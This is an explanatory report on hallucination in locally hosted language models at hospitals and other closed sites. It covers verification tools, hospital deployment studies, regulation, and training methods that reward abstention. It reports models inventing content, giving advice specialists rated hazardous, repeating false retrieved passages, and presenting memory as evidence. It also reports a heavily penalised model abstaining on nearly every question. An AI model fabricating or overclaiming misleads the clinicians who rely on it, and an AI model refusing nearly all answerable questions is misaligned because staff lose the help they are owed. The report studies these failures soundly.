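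A site can have a separate program check for gaps in the retrieved passages before the model answers, rather than rely on the model to notice them. RINSE, built by Chen and colleagues, checks whether the passages cover every part of the question and whether any passage offers an answer. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters then assesses whether the passages together are enough to answer the question. RINSE adds up the scores from these three checks.

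In a test that paired sufficient passages with insufficient ones, RINSE scored the sufficient passage higher in 83.7% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. A frontier model accessed over the internet did so in 78.4%. RINSE takes 36.5 milliseconds per question on one graphics processor, so a closed site could run it on every question. However, it still ranks about one pair in six incorrectly, and the site has to choose its own cut-off score.

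One test set is especially relevant to private documents because it consists of invented news, which no model can have learned in training, much as no model has learned a hospital's stock rule. On this set, four methods that judge sufficiency from the model's answer scored 50.3% to 52.0%, barely better than chance. RINSE, which uses only the question and the passages, scored 77.3%.

### HemingwAI

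HemingwAI, which the contractor ASRC Federal has built for the US Department of War, is designed for the fourth step, checking the finished answer. As Adams and Banerjee (2026) describe in *HemingwAI*, the software reduces each claim in an answer to three parts, such as "protamine, reverses, heparin", fetches reference passages for the claim, and marks the claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. Users see the answer with coloured highlights and can click through to the page behind each one.

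That last feature came from the testers. An early version named the right Army manual but left them to find the passage in several hundred pages, which made checking too slow to be useful. In a demonstration, a model expanded the acronym PIR as "Productive Intelligence Requirement". HemingwAI marked this as a contradiction and opened the paragraph containing the correct term, "Priority Intelligence Requirements".

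Adams and Banerjee tested HemingwAI on HaluBench, a public collection of about 15,000 questions with answers, some of them hallucinated. It was 11% to 21% better at identifying the hallucinated answers than Llama 3.2, a small open-weight model, working alone. The comparison favors HemingwAI because it had the reference passages in its database, while the baseline, as described, had only the question and the answer. Each run used just 100 examples, so chance could have shifted the results by several points.

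The pilot with military experts provides weaker evidence. ASRC Federal's own specialists asked the system about Army manuals, and Adams and Banerjee report "strong alignment" with the specialists' judgments but give no rate of agreement. No timings support the claim that HemingwAI reduces analysts' workload. Its makers designed it for air-gapped networks, but the hardware they list is in Amazon's cloud for government customers, so the published tests don't show how it performs on an air-gapped network.

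HemingwAI's confidence score is the share of an answer's claims that the tool can trace to the documents. If it can trace 18 of 22 claims, it displays 81.8%. The score doesn't measure how likely the other four are to be true. It also doesn't measure whether the documents are correct, so an answer copied faithfully from a cancelled manual would score 100%.

The "unverifiable" mark is probably the least reliable of the three. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a fact-checking contest in which no system scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. HemingwAI may do better because it works with a smaller and tidier collection than a contest about public claims does. But a site should test that mark separately, because overall accuracy can be high even when the system fails on the claims that a person needs to check.

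### Exact checks for numbers, looser checks for prose

A wrong serial number and an invented explanation need different kinds of check. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a system built at the University of Bamberg that treats them differently. It helps a publicly appointed and sworn expert witness in Germany write damage reports on medical devices for insurers, courts and public authorities. The expert's confidentiality duties and contracts prohibit sending case files to outside servers, so everything runs on one desktop computer with a powerful graphics card.

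Before the model writes anything, fixed rules check that the necessary information is there. A description of damage, for example, requires the device's type, category and serial number. If the serial number is missing, the category with a description of the damage and the party concerned is also enough. If both combinations are incomplete, the model doesn't write the text. In 100 test runs, these rules caught every missing item.

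Afterwards, the software compares the model's text with the source material. It compares dates, numbers and identifiers exactly, while allowing for differences in format. It accepts 03.11.2024 for 2024-11-03, but flags BF-1HTJO where the source has BF-1HTJ0, with a zero at the end. For ordinary sentences, it combines five measures of similarity. The results were:

| What the software checked | Invented or altered content caught | Missing content caught |
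|---|---|---|
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | 83% | 90% |
| Key phrases | 76% | 90% |
| Whole statements | 72% | 65% |

Even the exact check missed about one altered value in six, presumably because the software must recognise a string as an identifier before comparing it. Whole statements are harder to check, since a plausible fabrication can be worded much like a true statement. The table leaves out false alarms, which determine how much work the flags create.

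Sigloch and Benzmüller also timed the expert on three reports with the system and three without. With the system, writing took half as long and searching through documents took a third less time, but the final review took twice as long. Overall, the expert spent 30% less time. Six reports by one person are too few to give a reliable figure for anyone else. Still, a site that plans only for faster writing may cut the longer review short.

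### Evidence or memory?

Both systems compare an answer with documents. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) starts from a broader distinction between output that rests on evidence in the prompt and output that comes only from what the model learned in training. Both kinds of output are legitimate, but the model does harm when it presents memory as evidence.

Hintsanen's software estimates how much support an answer lacks:

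support deficit = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

A is the share of three attempts that agree, P measures how similar the answer stays when the software rewords the question, and C is the share of the answer's important words that also appear in the documents. The software withholds the answer if the deficit is above 0.55.

Without this gate, three older OpenAI models given 50 questions answered between 30% and 50% of them when they should have abstained. The gate reduced that share to between 18% and 24%. It did worst when two sources disagreed. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini picked one source, and the gate let the answer through 70% of the time. The answers that got through looked well supported because the models stuck firmly to one source. In those cases A was at least 0.67, P at least 0.46 and C at least 0.26, so the deficit was at most 0.54, just under the limit.

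A plain instruction to abstain did better than the gate in this test, and the two together left only 0% to 4% of such errors. When Hintsanen removed all documents from another 100 questions, GPT-3.5, the weakest model, followed the instruction to abstain only 62% of the time, but the gate stopped every remaining answer.

There are two reasons not to copy this gate as it stands. First, matching words is a crude test of support, since "the maximum dose is 40 mg" and "the maximum dose is 50 mg" share nearly all their words. Second, the test without documents counted every answer as a hallucination, even a correct one, so a model that named protamine from memory would have failed. A hospital would do better to use the distinction between documented and remembered statements for labelling, so that the pharmacist sees "from the stock rule, page 4" beside one statement and "from memory" beside another.

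### Calculators and record queries

Some questions require a tool rather than a passage from a document. Google released MedGemma 2, an open model for health care, on 3 December 2026. *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) presents it as a basis for clinical tools on servers or offline devices. *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it can query patient records, compute clinical scores and call other tools. The larger version has 25.2 billion parameters and is meant for hospital servers. The smaller one is meant for phones, tablets and laptops, including offline clinic workstations.

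These are Google's descriptions of what the model can do. A hospital can't learn from them how often the model will choose the right tool or enter the right values, and those steps are where errors are likely. If the model enters 45,000 units of heparin instead of 4,500, the calculator will return 450 mg of protamine, which is the correct result for the wrong dose. It is safer for the software to take the heparin dose straight from the record and show it next to the result.

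An empty result can also be ambiguous. If a query for allergies returns nothing, the patient may have none, or nobody may have asked, so the model should write "no allergies recorded".

### What organisations report

Accounts from organisations that use such systems rarely include error rates. The outline of Gheorghe-Roman's talk describes a service in production on an air-gapped defence network. It covers the limits of local hardware and the difficulty of giving a model tools without outside services, but includes no measurements.

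In November 2024, PG&E announced that it was installing a document search system from the start-up Atomic Canyon, on PG&E's own hardware, at Diablo Canyon, California's last working nuclear power plant. The companies promised that staff would find technical documents faster. This is a sensible first use, because an engineer who opens a document can see immediately whether it is the right one. But engineers also need to know how often the search misses a document that matters, and a promise of speed doesn't tell them that.

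In a customer story on OpenAI's website, Morgan Stanley reports that more than 98% of its adviser teams use an assistant that answers from the bank's own documents. That shows the assistant is popular, and perhaps useful, but it doesn't measure how accurate the answers are. The assistant also relies on OpenAI's models rather than a sealed local one.

The best independent measurement comes from law. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Varun Magesh and colleagues tested research tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell to law firms. The tools retrieve passages from professionally edited legal databases, and their makers had advertised them as avoiding or even eliminating hallucinations. Retrieval helped, but the tools still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval. The tools run online and have changed since the tests, but few closed sites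 have a document collection as good as theirs.

### Whether the documents are current, and whether they are right

One of the errors in that study involved a real case. When asked about abortion law, a tool described the standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The case was rightly still in the database, since lawyers need old cases. A checker that compared the answer with the text of *Casey* would have marked it as supported.

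Old versions cause the same trouble at any site that keeps them. In the HemingwAI pilot, the experts asked for a comparison of the 2022 and 2025 editions of an Army manual, so the collection had to contain both. The index should record which edition is in force, and the software should include this in the prompt with the passage. Some models can detect contradictions between documents by themselves. In LIT-RAGBench, Claude Sonnet 4 detected every one, but many other models relied on a single source.

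The person who maintains a hospital's own rule can guarantee that the indexed copy is the latest, but nobody inside the hospital can do that for a national guideline. A local copy shortens the time in which the guideline could have changed unnoticed. If the guideline changes once every five years, a copy that staff brought in four months ago lowers the chance of an unnoticed change from the earlier 15% to about 6%. The model should give the date of the copy, because its answer reflects the guideline as of that date.

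A current document can also be wrong. Setiawan took passages that answered a question, replaced the answer with a false one, and mixed each altered passage with four that contained no answer. One altered passage about a song named the singer as Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn. The three small models were told to abstain if information was lacking, but they still answered 41.6% of these questions. Of those answers, 63% repeated the false answer and only 3% were correct. As in Zhou and colleagues' experiment with misleading passages, a model that repeated the false answer was following its instructions, because the passages did contain an answer.

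Setiawan also tried checking answers against the model's memory. The software asked each question again without the passages and withheld the original answer if the model confidently gave a different one. This cut the answers based on altered passages to 13.3%. But when the passages were correct, the models answered only 33.4% of questions, down from 79.3%, because the answers from memory were often wrong or worded differently. A closed site using this check would mostly discard good documents that didn't match a small model's memory. It makes more sense to show the mismatch to someone who can find out which is right.

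With the stock rule and a copy of the guideline in the index, the model could now tell the pharmacist: "The pharmacy's stock rule, revised in March, requires twelve vials. Our copy of the national guideline dates from August, so I can't tell whether it changed last month." This answers the question about the vials, but the pharmacist still has to contact the publisher about the guideline.

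## What have hospitals that run their own models found?

Hospitals have studied their own models by measuring how much staff use and like them, and by having doctors grade the answers. The grading results are considerably worse than the results on use and satisfaction.

### What staff reported

At the Brussels hospital, 28 senior physicians from nine specialties tried the Qwen3-235B assistant for a month. Griot and colleagues report that 18 of them used it daily and five stopped using it. The hospital then opened it to all its physicians, nurses and students. Between 8 May and 13 October 2025, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations with it, mostly to find something in a record, summarise documents or draft a note.

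Users rated few of the answers, and the share they rated fell. In the pilot, they rated 47 of 815 answers (5.8%), 25 positively and 22 negatively. In the five months after the wider launch, they rated 190, fewer than 1% of the answers, 90 positively and 100 negatively. Negative ratings therefore fell from about 27 per 1,000 answers to about 5, but this doesn't mean the answers improved, since the negative share of the ratings rose slightly, from 47% to 53%.

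One physician complained that the assistant had hallucinated when it wrote that palliative care was under consideration for a patient. The notes didn't mention this, but the physician added that it was correct. Software that compared the answer with the record would have flagged the claim, and only someone who knew the patient could have verified it.

A positive rating didn't always mean the answer was correct either. One user approved an answer while pointing out that it had misreported an eye operation. The surgeon had operated on two muscles, but the assistant said both procedures were on the same one.

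Another physician commented that the assistant seemed to have access to imaging reports but not to pathology. The hospital's software had indexed some pathology results incorrectly, so the model never received them. The word "seemed" suggests that the physician had to infer this from what was missing. A line such as "I have no pathology reports for this patient" would have made that unnecessary, and the software could have supplied it by listing the types of document it had found.

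The university hospital in Magdeburg surveyed users of its own platform two months after launch. The platform ran Llama 3.2 90B, an open-weight model from Meta, and didn't yet have retrieval. Grünig and colleagues received 91 complete responses from 322 registered users. About 60% of respondents were extremely or moderately satisfied with the quality of the platform's answers, and 44% said it saved them at least half an hour a week.

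Twelve respondents (13%) complained of false answers, such as invented references. None of the ten questions asked about errors, so these twelve raised the problem in a box for wishes and comments. The share of users who had noticed a false answer was probably higher, and others may have received one without noticing.

Satisfaction and usage figures leave out mistakes that nobody notices. Suppose 5% of 20,000 answers contain a mistake. If users notice half of these 1,000 mistakes and report 1% of the ones they notice, the hospital receives five reports. It would still receive five if the number of mistakes doubled and users became half as likely to report the ones they notice. Reported time savings have a similar flaw, because staff who accept answers without checking them save the most time.

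Griot and colleagues designed their study to measure adoption, and deliberately left out clinical outcomes and time savings. In their author summary, they conclude that language models "can be safely integrated into real hospital systems" with strong safeguards and clear oversight. The study shows that staff will use such a system, but that doesn't establish that it is safe. Griot and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion, where they say that voluntary ratings may not be enough to supervise the assistant, and that the hospital may also need to sample conversations and look for errors automatically.

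### Finding, translating and removing information

Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026), in *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital*, tested six open-weight models of 8 to 24 billion parameters on French-language records from the university hospital in Lausanne. None of the models had search, retrieval or worked examples.

The easiest task used 500 discharge letters. The researchers added two sentences to half of them, one saying that a dinosaur was called Jackson and another, much later in the letter, saying that Jackson was purple. They then asked each model the dinosaur's colour. Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small found the answer more than 99% of the time. Meditron3-Phi4, a model tuned for medicine, found it only 61% of the time.

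The other letters didn't mention a dinosaur, so there was no colour to report. Five of the six models had a precision of 100%, meaning every answer they gave was right, so they apparently never made up a colour. The sixth, Meditron3 8B, got about one in ten of its answers wrong. These results are encouraging, but a model is unlikely to guess the colour of a dinosaur in a discharge letter. It would be more likely to guess a missing potassium reading, because most patients' readings fall within a familiar range.

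For translation into English, clinicians checked 20 letters per model for content that wasn't in the original:

| Model | Letters with invented content |
|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 0 of 20 |
| Llama 3.1 | 1 of 20 |
| Falcon3 | 1 of 20 |
| Phi4 | 2 of 20 |
| Meditron3 8B | 2 of 20 |
| Meditron3-Phi4 | 11 of 20 |

The 55% rate for Meditron3-Phi4 is therefore an outlier. Xu and colleagues attribute its poor translations to its medical fine-tuning, which left it cutting off its output after about 1,000 tokens. The cutoff explains missing text better than invented text. A test on 20 letters also doesn't prove that Mistral Small is safe, because a model that invents something in one letter in ten would still have a 12% chance of translating all 20 without inventing anything.

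The models were poor at finding the names, dates, addresses and other identifiers that a hospital must remove before it shares a record. On the F1 score, where 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.34 overall. An older and much smaller kind of language model, which the hospital had trained on about 3,000 of its own documents, scored 0.94. Mistral Small scored 0.84 on names but only 0.06 on telephone numbers. The other five models scored zero on names. Meditron3 8B gave the name "John Doe" for every document, perhaps because its safety training had taught it to use placeholders. Its output would have looked orderly even though every real name was still in the text.

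Griot and colleagues say that smaller models now perform about as well as large ones on many retrieval and summarising tasks, and can run on hardware costing less than $50,000, compared with $400,000 for the Brussels server. The Lausanne tests support this for simple lookup but not for summaries. All six models scored poorly on word overlap, a crude measure of a summary's quality. Clinicians who reviewed versions of 14 letters rewritten for patients also rated the accuracy of the treatment plans and the instructions to patients below neutral.

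### Advice that specialists called dangerous

Doctors at the university hospital in Mainz tested whether models small enough for an ordinary laptop could recommend treatment. Buhr, Seifen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Locally Run Large Language Models*, took 30 real ear, nose and throat cases, removed the doctor's conclusions from the notes, and asked three models for a diagnosis and treatment. Three consultants then rated the answers, along with those of the doctors who had treated the patients. Each source of advice received 90 ratings:

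| Source of advice | Ratings that called it hazardous |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 49 (54%) |
| Gemma 2 | 42 (47%) |
| Mistral Nemo | 29 (32%) |
| Treating doctors | 1 (1%) |

One patient was a three-year-old girl with fluid behind her eardrums and suspected enlarged adenoids. Her doctor recommended removing the adenoids and inserting drains. Gemma 2 recommended an operation to repair the eardrum, and Llama 3 recommended speech therapy and removing her tonsils. For another patient, whose chronic sinusitis was well controlled with cortisone, both models added unnecessary antibiotics.

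The gap between the models and the doctors is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the consultants worked in the same department as the treating doctors and were used to their style of writing. They also recognised the models' answers as machine-written at least 97% of the time, so the comparison wasn't really blind. All three consultants agreed on whether an answer was hazardous in only 64% of cases. But a difference in style doesn't explain an error like recommending the wrong operation on a child.

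Buhr and colleagues also compared the laptop models with GPT-4o, running online, on ten simulated cases. The consultants called GPT-4o's advice hazardous in one of 30 ratings, compared with seven for Gemma 2, seven for Mistral Nemo and 16 for Llama 3. The hazardous rating for GPT-4o concerned a suspicious lymph node in the neck. The doctor recommended removing it, while GPT-4o suggested a needle biopsy, blood tests, a scan and a follow-up appointment. Buhr and colleagues think the consultant probably objected because GPT-4o hadn't committed to a procedure.

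If so, this kind of grading can penalise a model for leaving a question open, even when the notes don't settle it. The instructions also discouraged caveats by limiting the diagnosis and treatment to 100 words. That left little room to explain, for example, that the choice between two operations depended on another test result.

The Lausanne researchers got similarly poor results when they asked the models for diagnoses and treatment plans in ten neurology cases. Three clinicians graded the answers, and no model earned a "satisfied" rating on any criterion, including safety. The models in both studies date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer small models are probably better, but a hospital still using one of these would get the same poor results.

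### DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

Hospitals adopted local models fastest in China, after DeepSeek released R1, a low-cost open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, searched the websites and WeChat accounts of the country's top 100 hospitals. The first hospital announced a DeepSeek system on 10 February. A month later there were 37 systems in 33 hospitals, and by late June there were 58 in 48 hospitals. More than 820 hospitals across China had adopted DeepSeek by early May, according to *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026).

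Supporters pointed to large gains in efficiency. *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (2025) reports that following up patients became 40 times as efficient. Critics, including Wong Tien Yin of Tsinghua University, warned in the medical journal JAMA that the rollout was happening too fast. The Star's *DeepSeek's AI in hospitals is 'too fast, too soon'* (2025) summarises their concern that some clinicians may rely too heavily on plausible but false answers, while more careful ones will have to check the output when time is short. Running the model locally helps with privacy, but it makes each hospital responsible for security, which many lack the means to provide. Wong told The Wire China that the whole process of training, evaluating and testing such models in health care "has not been clearly defined".

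The hospitals' own announcements support the critics. Of the 58 systems Jiang and colleagues found, 35 were meant to help with diagnosis and 23 with treatment or medication. Hospitals said they had tested 21 before use and gave results for 13, but none explained its testing methods. Only one hospital mentioned tracing the model's citations, and only one said that physicians must take final responsibility.

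Hospitals that published results reported 90% to 100% accuracy in diagnosis, higher than the 62% to 89% found in published studies that compared DeepSeek's diagnoses with known answers. The hospitals may have used easier cases or narrower tasks, and they may have tested more than they disclosed, but outsiders can't tell without seeing their methods.

"DeepSeek" can also mean very different models. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare*, looked at ten hospitals outside the top 20. Only two ran the full version, which has 671 billion parameters. Four ran a 32-billion version, three ran a 70-billion version, and one ran both of the smaller versions. These smaller versions are distilled, which means they were trained to imitate the full model. Lv and colleagues estimate that the full version costs at least 2 million yuan a year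 to run, compared with 100,000 to 300,000 for the 32-billion version. In the survey of top hospitals, the announcements for 32 of the 58 systems didn't give the version, so readers couldn't tell which test results applied.

Yang and colleagues tested the full R1, though on DeepSeek's own online platform instead of a hospital server. They used 50 real records from ten Chinese hospitals, translated into English, and had two specialists grade each answer:

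| Task | R1's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Extracting information from the record | 97.7% |
| Making inferences from it | 85% |
| Summarising it | 83.5% |
| Giving a complete and correct diagnosis | 64% |

A reasoning version of GPT-4o also got 64% of the diagnoses right, so R1's weakness in diagnosis didn't come from being open-weight. Many of the other diagnoses were partly right. Across all seven models in the study, 44 of the 136 partly correct diagnoses claimed more than the evidence supported. For example, one model diagnosed a mature teratoma, a specific type of benign ovarian tumour, when the record hadn't established the type. The safer answer would have been "benign ovarian tumour; the record doesn't establish the type".

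The researchers left three admission notes out of the diagnosis test because the notes were ambiguous. This makes sense when measuring accuracy, since graders need a clear right answer, but it also removed the notes on which a model most needed to say that it couldn't tell.

Other studies of R1 had mixed results. It detected 83% to 89% of the errors in two sets of Chinese radiology reports, according to *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*. *The clinical application potential assessment of the Deepseek-R1 large language model* found it more accurate than physicians on structured lung cancer tasks, but R1 sometimes invented values or guideline entries when the input lacked the information it needed. The researchers didn't count how often this happened.

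A later review, Zhang (2026), describes the evidence on DeepSeek in medicine as "predominantly low-quality and simulation-based". None of the 27 studies that Jiang and colleagues reviewed had tested a system in the form a hospital had installed. In May 2026, China Daily's *Digitized medical services scale up, but real-world performance remains uneven* (2026) described the use of AI in Chinese health care as "highly selective", which suggests that announcements in 2025 didn't always lead to wide use.

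### Did any model flag what it couldn't verify?

None of these hospital studies measured whether a model flagged the claims it couldn't verify. Some results come close:

| Study | Who checked the answers | What held up best | Closest result to a test of flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels | Clinicians who chose to leave a rating | No task graded | Reports of hallucinations and omissions |
| Magdeburg | Users, from memory, in a survey | No task graded | Unprompted complaints about false answers |
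| Mainz | Three consultants | Neither diagnosis nor treatment was good enough | One bad rating, probably for not committing to a procedure |
| Lausanne | Answer keys and clinicians | Finding a fact in a letter | Letters with no dinosaur in them |
| Yang and colleagues | Two specialists per record | Extracting facts from a record | Diagnoses that went beyond the evidence |

Jiang and colleagues' review has a category for uncertainty, defined as how unsure DeepSeek is about its output, but lists no hospitals or studies under it. The researchers behind the on-premise diagnostic agent tested a rule for deferring doubtful cases, but none of the hospitals in the table did.

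The studies don't show that any task is safe without a check. Extraction comes closest, with R1 getting seven of 300 questions wrong, and it is also the easiest to check. If a model gives a potassium reading and the software shows the line it came from, a nurse can compare the two in seconds. Checking a recommended operation takes a specialist, and a hospital with one available would need the model's advice less.

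The Brussels assistant lists the documents behind each answer and links to many of them, which helps clinicians check statements that came from the record. But the list covers the whole answer, so it doesn't show which sentences the model wrote from memory, and a long list of real documents may make those sentences look better supported than they are. Griot and colleagues don't report how often clinicians opened the sources.

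Staff also ask the models for advice. In Brussels, 1,643 conversations, or 11%, were about clinical decisions. The Brussels study didn't grade the advice its model, Qwen3-235B, gave. That advice may well be much better than the advice from the models in the Lausanne study, because Qwen3-235B has about ten times as many parameters as the largest of them.

### What US and EU rules expect clinicians to be able to review

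In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals must be able to independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on this condition in 2022 and revised it in January 2026. The 2022 version recommends describing the software's method and data in plain language, showing the patient information relevant to the recommendation, and pointing out missing or unexpected inputs. In that version, the FDA didn't consider the exemption suitable for urgent decisions, because the clinician may not have time for a review. Software that doesn't meet the condition is still allowed, but the FDA can regulate it as a device.

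Suppose a model recommends 35 mg of protamine. If the answer shows the heparin dose from the patient's record, the calculation, and the passage on the product label that gives the ratio of protamine to heparin, the pharmacist can review every step. If the model recalled the ratio from training, the pharmacist has no source to open. A flag on the ratio would show the pharmacist which step to look up, but it probably wouldn't satisfy the American condition by itself, because the basis would still be missing.

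Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into class IIa or higher, above the lowest-risk class. The Brussels hospital puts its assistant in class IIa and has notified the Belgian regulator of it as an in-house device, meaning one that a hospital makes and uses itself. A hospital with an in-house device must, among other things, review its experience with the device in clinical use and correct any problems. Ratings cover fewer than 1% of the assistant's answers, so they provide little evidence for such a review.

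The EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Act doesn't explicitly require a source for each recommendation, but a clinician can hardly interpret an answer correctly without knowing whether a figure came from the patient's record or from the model's memory.

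It is less clear whether these duties apply to a system like the one in Brussels. A medical device counts as high-risk under the Act if an outside body has to assess it, and in-house devices don't go through that assessment. Griot and colleagues followed the high-risk requirements anyway by documenting known limitations, training users, and adding safeguards to the interface against inappropriate reliance on the assistant.

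Regulation can also slow updates. Buhr and colleagues call for a fast track for minor changes, so that useful updates don't need a complete new approval. At a closed hospital, any wait for approval adds to the usual delay in bringing in a new model.

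## How can the behaviour be trained?

The hospitals in those studies mostly ran their models as the developers had released them. But anyone who can download a model's weights can also change them, so a site whose model invents trial dates doesn't have to wait for the developer to fix it. Researchers have edited the answers a model learns from, changed what its training rewards, or left the model unchanged and used separate software to decide which of its answers to show. Most of their experiments used models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small even for a model run in a hospital.

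### Editing the answers a model learns from

R-Tuning, a method from 2024, teaches a model to abstain by training it on examples. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a version in which they asked a model every training question 256 times. If none of the answers was right, they replaced the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know". They then trained the finished model a little further on the edited data, a step called fine-tuning.

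This sorts the questions crudely, because one lucky guess in 256 counts as knowledge. If a model spread its guesses about an unknown birthday evenly over the year, it would give the right date at least once in 256 tries about half the time. Fine-tuning would then teach it to state a date it doesn't know.

HALT edits parts of answers instead of whole ones. Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026), in *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, build the training data in four steps:

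1. The model drafts an answer to each training question.
2. Software splits the draft into separate claims or steps.
3. A second model, which has the correct answer, marks each piece right or wrong.
4. Software removes the wrong pieces, and what remains becomes the training answer.

The software deletes only the wrong claims from a biography, because the other claims don't depend on them. Each step of a calculation depends on the one before, so the software cuts everything from the first mistake onwards and writes "Unsure from here" instead. If the model converted a heparin dose correctly and then used the wrong ratio for protamine, the training answer would keep the conversion and replace the rest with that phrase.

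Researchers can adjust a model's caution by collecting several drafts and choosing which one to edit. The worst draft contains the fewest correct claims, so a model trained on the edited version learns to write less. At the most cautious setting, the share of Llama 3 70B's claims that were correct rose from 51% to 87% across biographies, maths, coding and medicine, but its answers were only 53% as complete as those from ordinary fine-tuning.

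However, readers cannot tell when the model has deleted a claim. If a pharmacist asks which drugs interact with heparin and the model omits the ones it is unsure of, the list will look complete. An earlier preprint, *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025), includes a variant that keeps such claims and marks them "Unsure", which would suit a hospital better. The method also needs a capable grader. The researchers used Llama 3 405B, which still mislabelled between 0.27 and 1.14 pieces per answer on average, depending on the subject.

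### A reward for "I don't know"

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question, a grader scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. A common algorithm, GRPO, compares each score with the average for the group:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

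Suppose a model writes four answers about the date of a small trial, two of them wrong and two saying "I don't know". If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores −1, all four get the same score, so the model learns nothing about abstaining. Wei and colleagues' method, TruthRL, scores an abstention 0. The average is then −0.5, so training encourages the abstentions and discourages the wrong answers. But if two answers are right, one is wrong and one is an abstention, the average is 0.25, so training discourages the abstention too.

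The table shows the average results for Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of questions, with and without retrieved documents. In the remaining responses, the model abstained.

| Training | From memory: right | From memory: wrong | With documents: right | With documents: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 37.7% | 54.1% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 41.1% | 58.9% |
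| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 40.1% | 48.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstention scored as wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% |

When answering from memory, models trained with R-Tuning and TruthRL abstained almost equally often, on 47% and 48% of questions. The TruthRL model gave 11 more right answers and 13 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions, so it lost far fewer right answers by abstaining.

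### Choosing the penalty

TruthRL treats a wrong answer as exactly as bad as a right one is good. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, let the penalty vary. In their method, Reinforced Hesitation, a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. As with the scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above

λ / (1 + λ)

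The threshold is 50% when the penalty λ is 1, and 10/11, or about 91%, when λ is 10. A model with an 80% chance of being right should therefore answer when λ is 1, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points. It should abstain when λ is 10, because its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 points.

The researchers trained a separate copy of a model for each penalty. For maths, they used Qwen3.5-4B and competition problems. For medicine, they used the smaller Qwen3-1.7B and short exam questions, most of which test recall.

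| λ | Threshold | Maths: answered | Maths: right when answered | Medicine: answered | Medicine: right when answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 99.9% | 88.6% | 100% | 50.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 93.9% | 93.3% | 53.8% | 59.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 91.8% | 93.4% | 21.1% | 75.5% |
| 5 | 83% | 87.0% | 94.0% | 7.3% | 87.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 65.6% | 95.8% | 0.4% | Not reported |

The medical model trained with the highest penalty for wrong answers abstained on almost every question. This was sensible given its incentives, because no version of this small model was right more than 87% of the time on the questions it answered. A hospital that sets a strict penalty for a weak model will get a model that is safe but useless, and should install a better one.

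The models also had more trouble telling which medical facts they lacked than which maths problems they couldn't solve. The unpenalised maths model got 88% of all problems right, but only 34% of those the model trained with λ = 1 abstained on. For the medical models, the figures were 50% overall and 38% on the abstained questions. The medical gap is smaller partly because guessing among four options gets a quarter of the questions right, but a pharmacy's questions are closer to the medical set than to competition maths.

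Ideally, a single model would adjust to whatever penalty the prompt states. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one on the maths problems. Its abstention rate changed by 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalty, compared with a range of 34 points across the separately trained models. For now, a hospital that wanted different thresholds for office questions and doses would need two trained copies of the model.

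### Naming what is missing

The trained models often gave unhelpful reasons for abstaining. Mohamadi and colleagues read 44 abstentions on logic puzzles, and in 59% of them the model cited time or effort, with phrases such as "This is taking too long". A pharmacist can't act on that reason, but could respond to "I don't have your hospital's stock rule" by pasting in the rule.

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) describes a way to reward a model for admitting that it can't answer a question and explaining what is missing. Liang and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on about 70% answerable questions and 30% unanswerable ones, such as a question that asks for the value of x² + y without defining y. On an unanswerable question, the model earns 0.3 points for "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it correctly explains what is missing. A small verifier model checks the explanation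 against a reference. Liang and colleagues report that the trained model handled unanswerable questions about as well as much larger systems, including DeepSeek-R1, and kept its performance on answerable ones.

For an answerable question, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and "I don't know" loses 1. This discourages lazy refusals, but it makes guessing better than abstaining whenever the question has an answer somewhere. Even a model with no chance of guessing right should abstain only if it thinks the question is more likely than not to be unanswerable. The reward suits the missing stock rule, but it would teach a model to guess the date of a small trial. On a closed site the model should abstain in both cases, so training for one would have to replace these scores with something like TruthRL's.

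### Rewarding honest confidence

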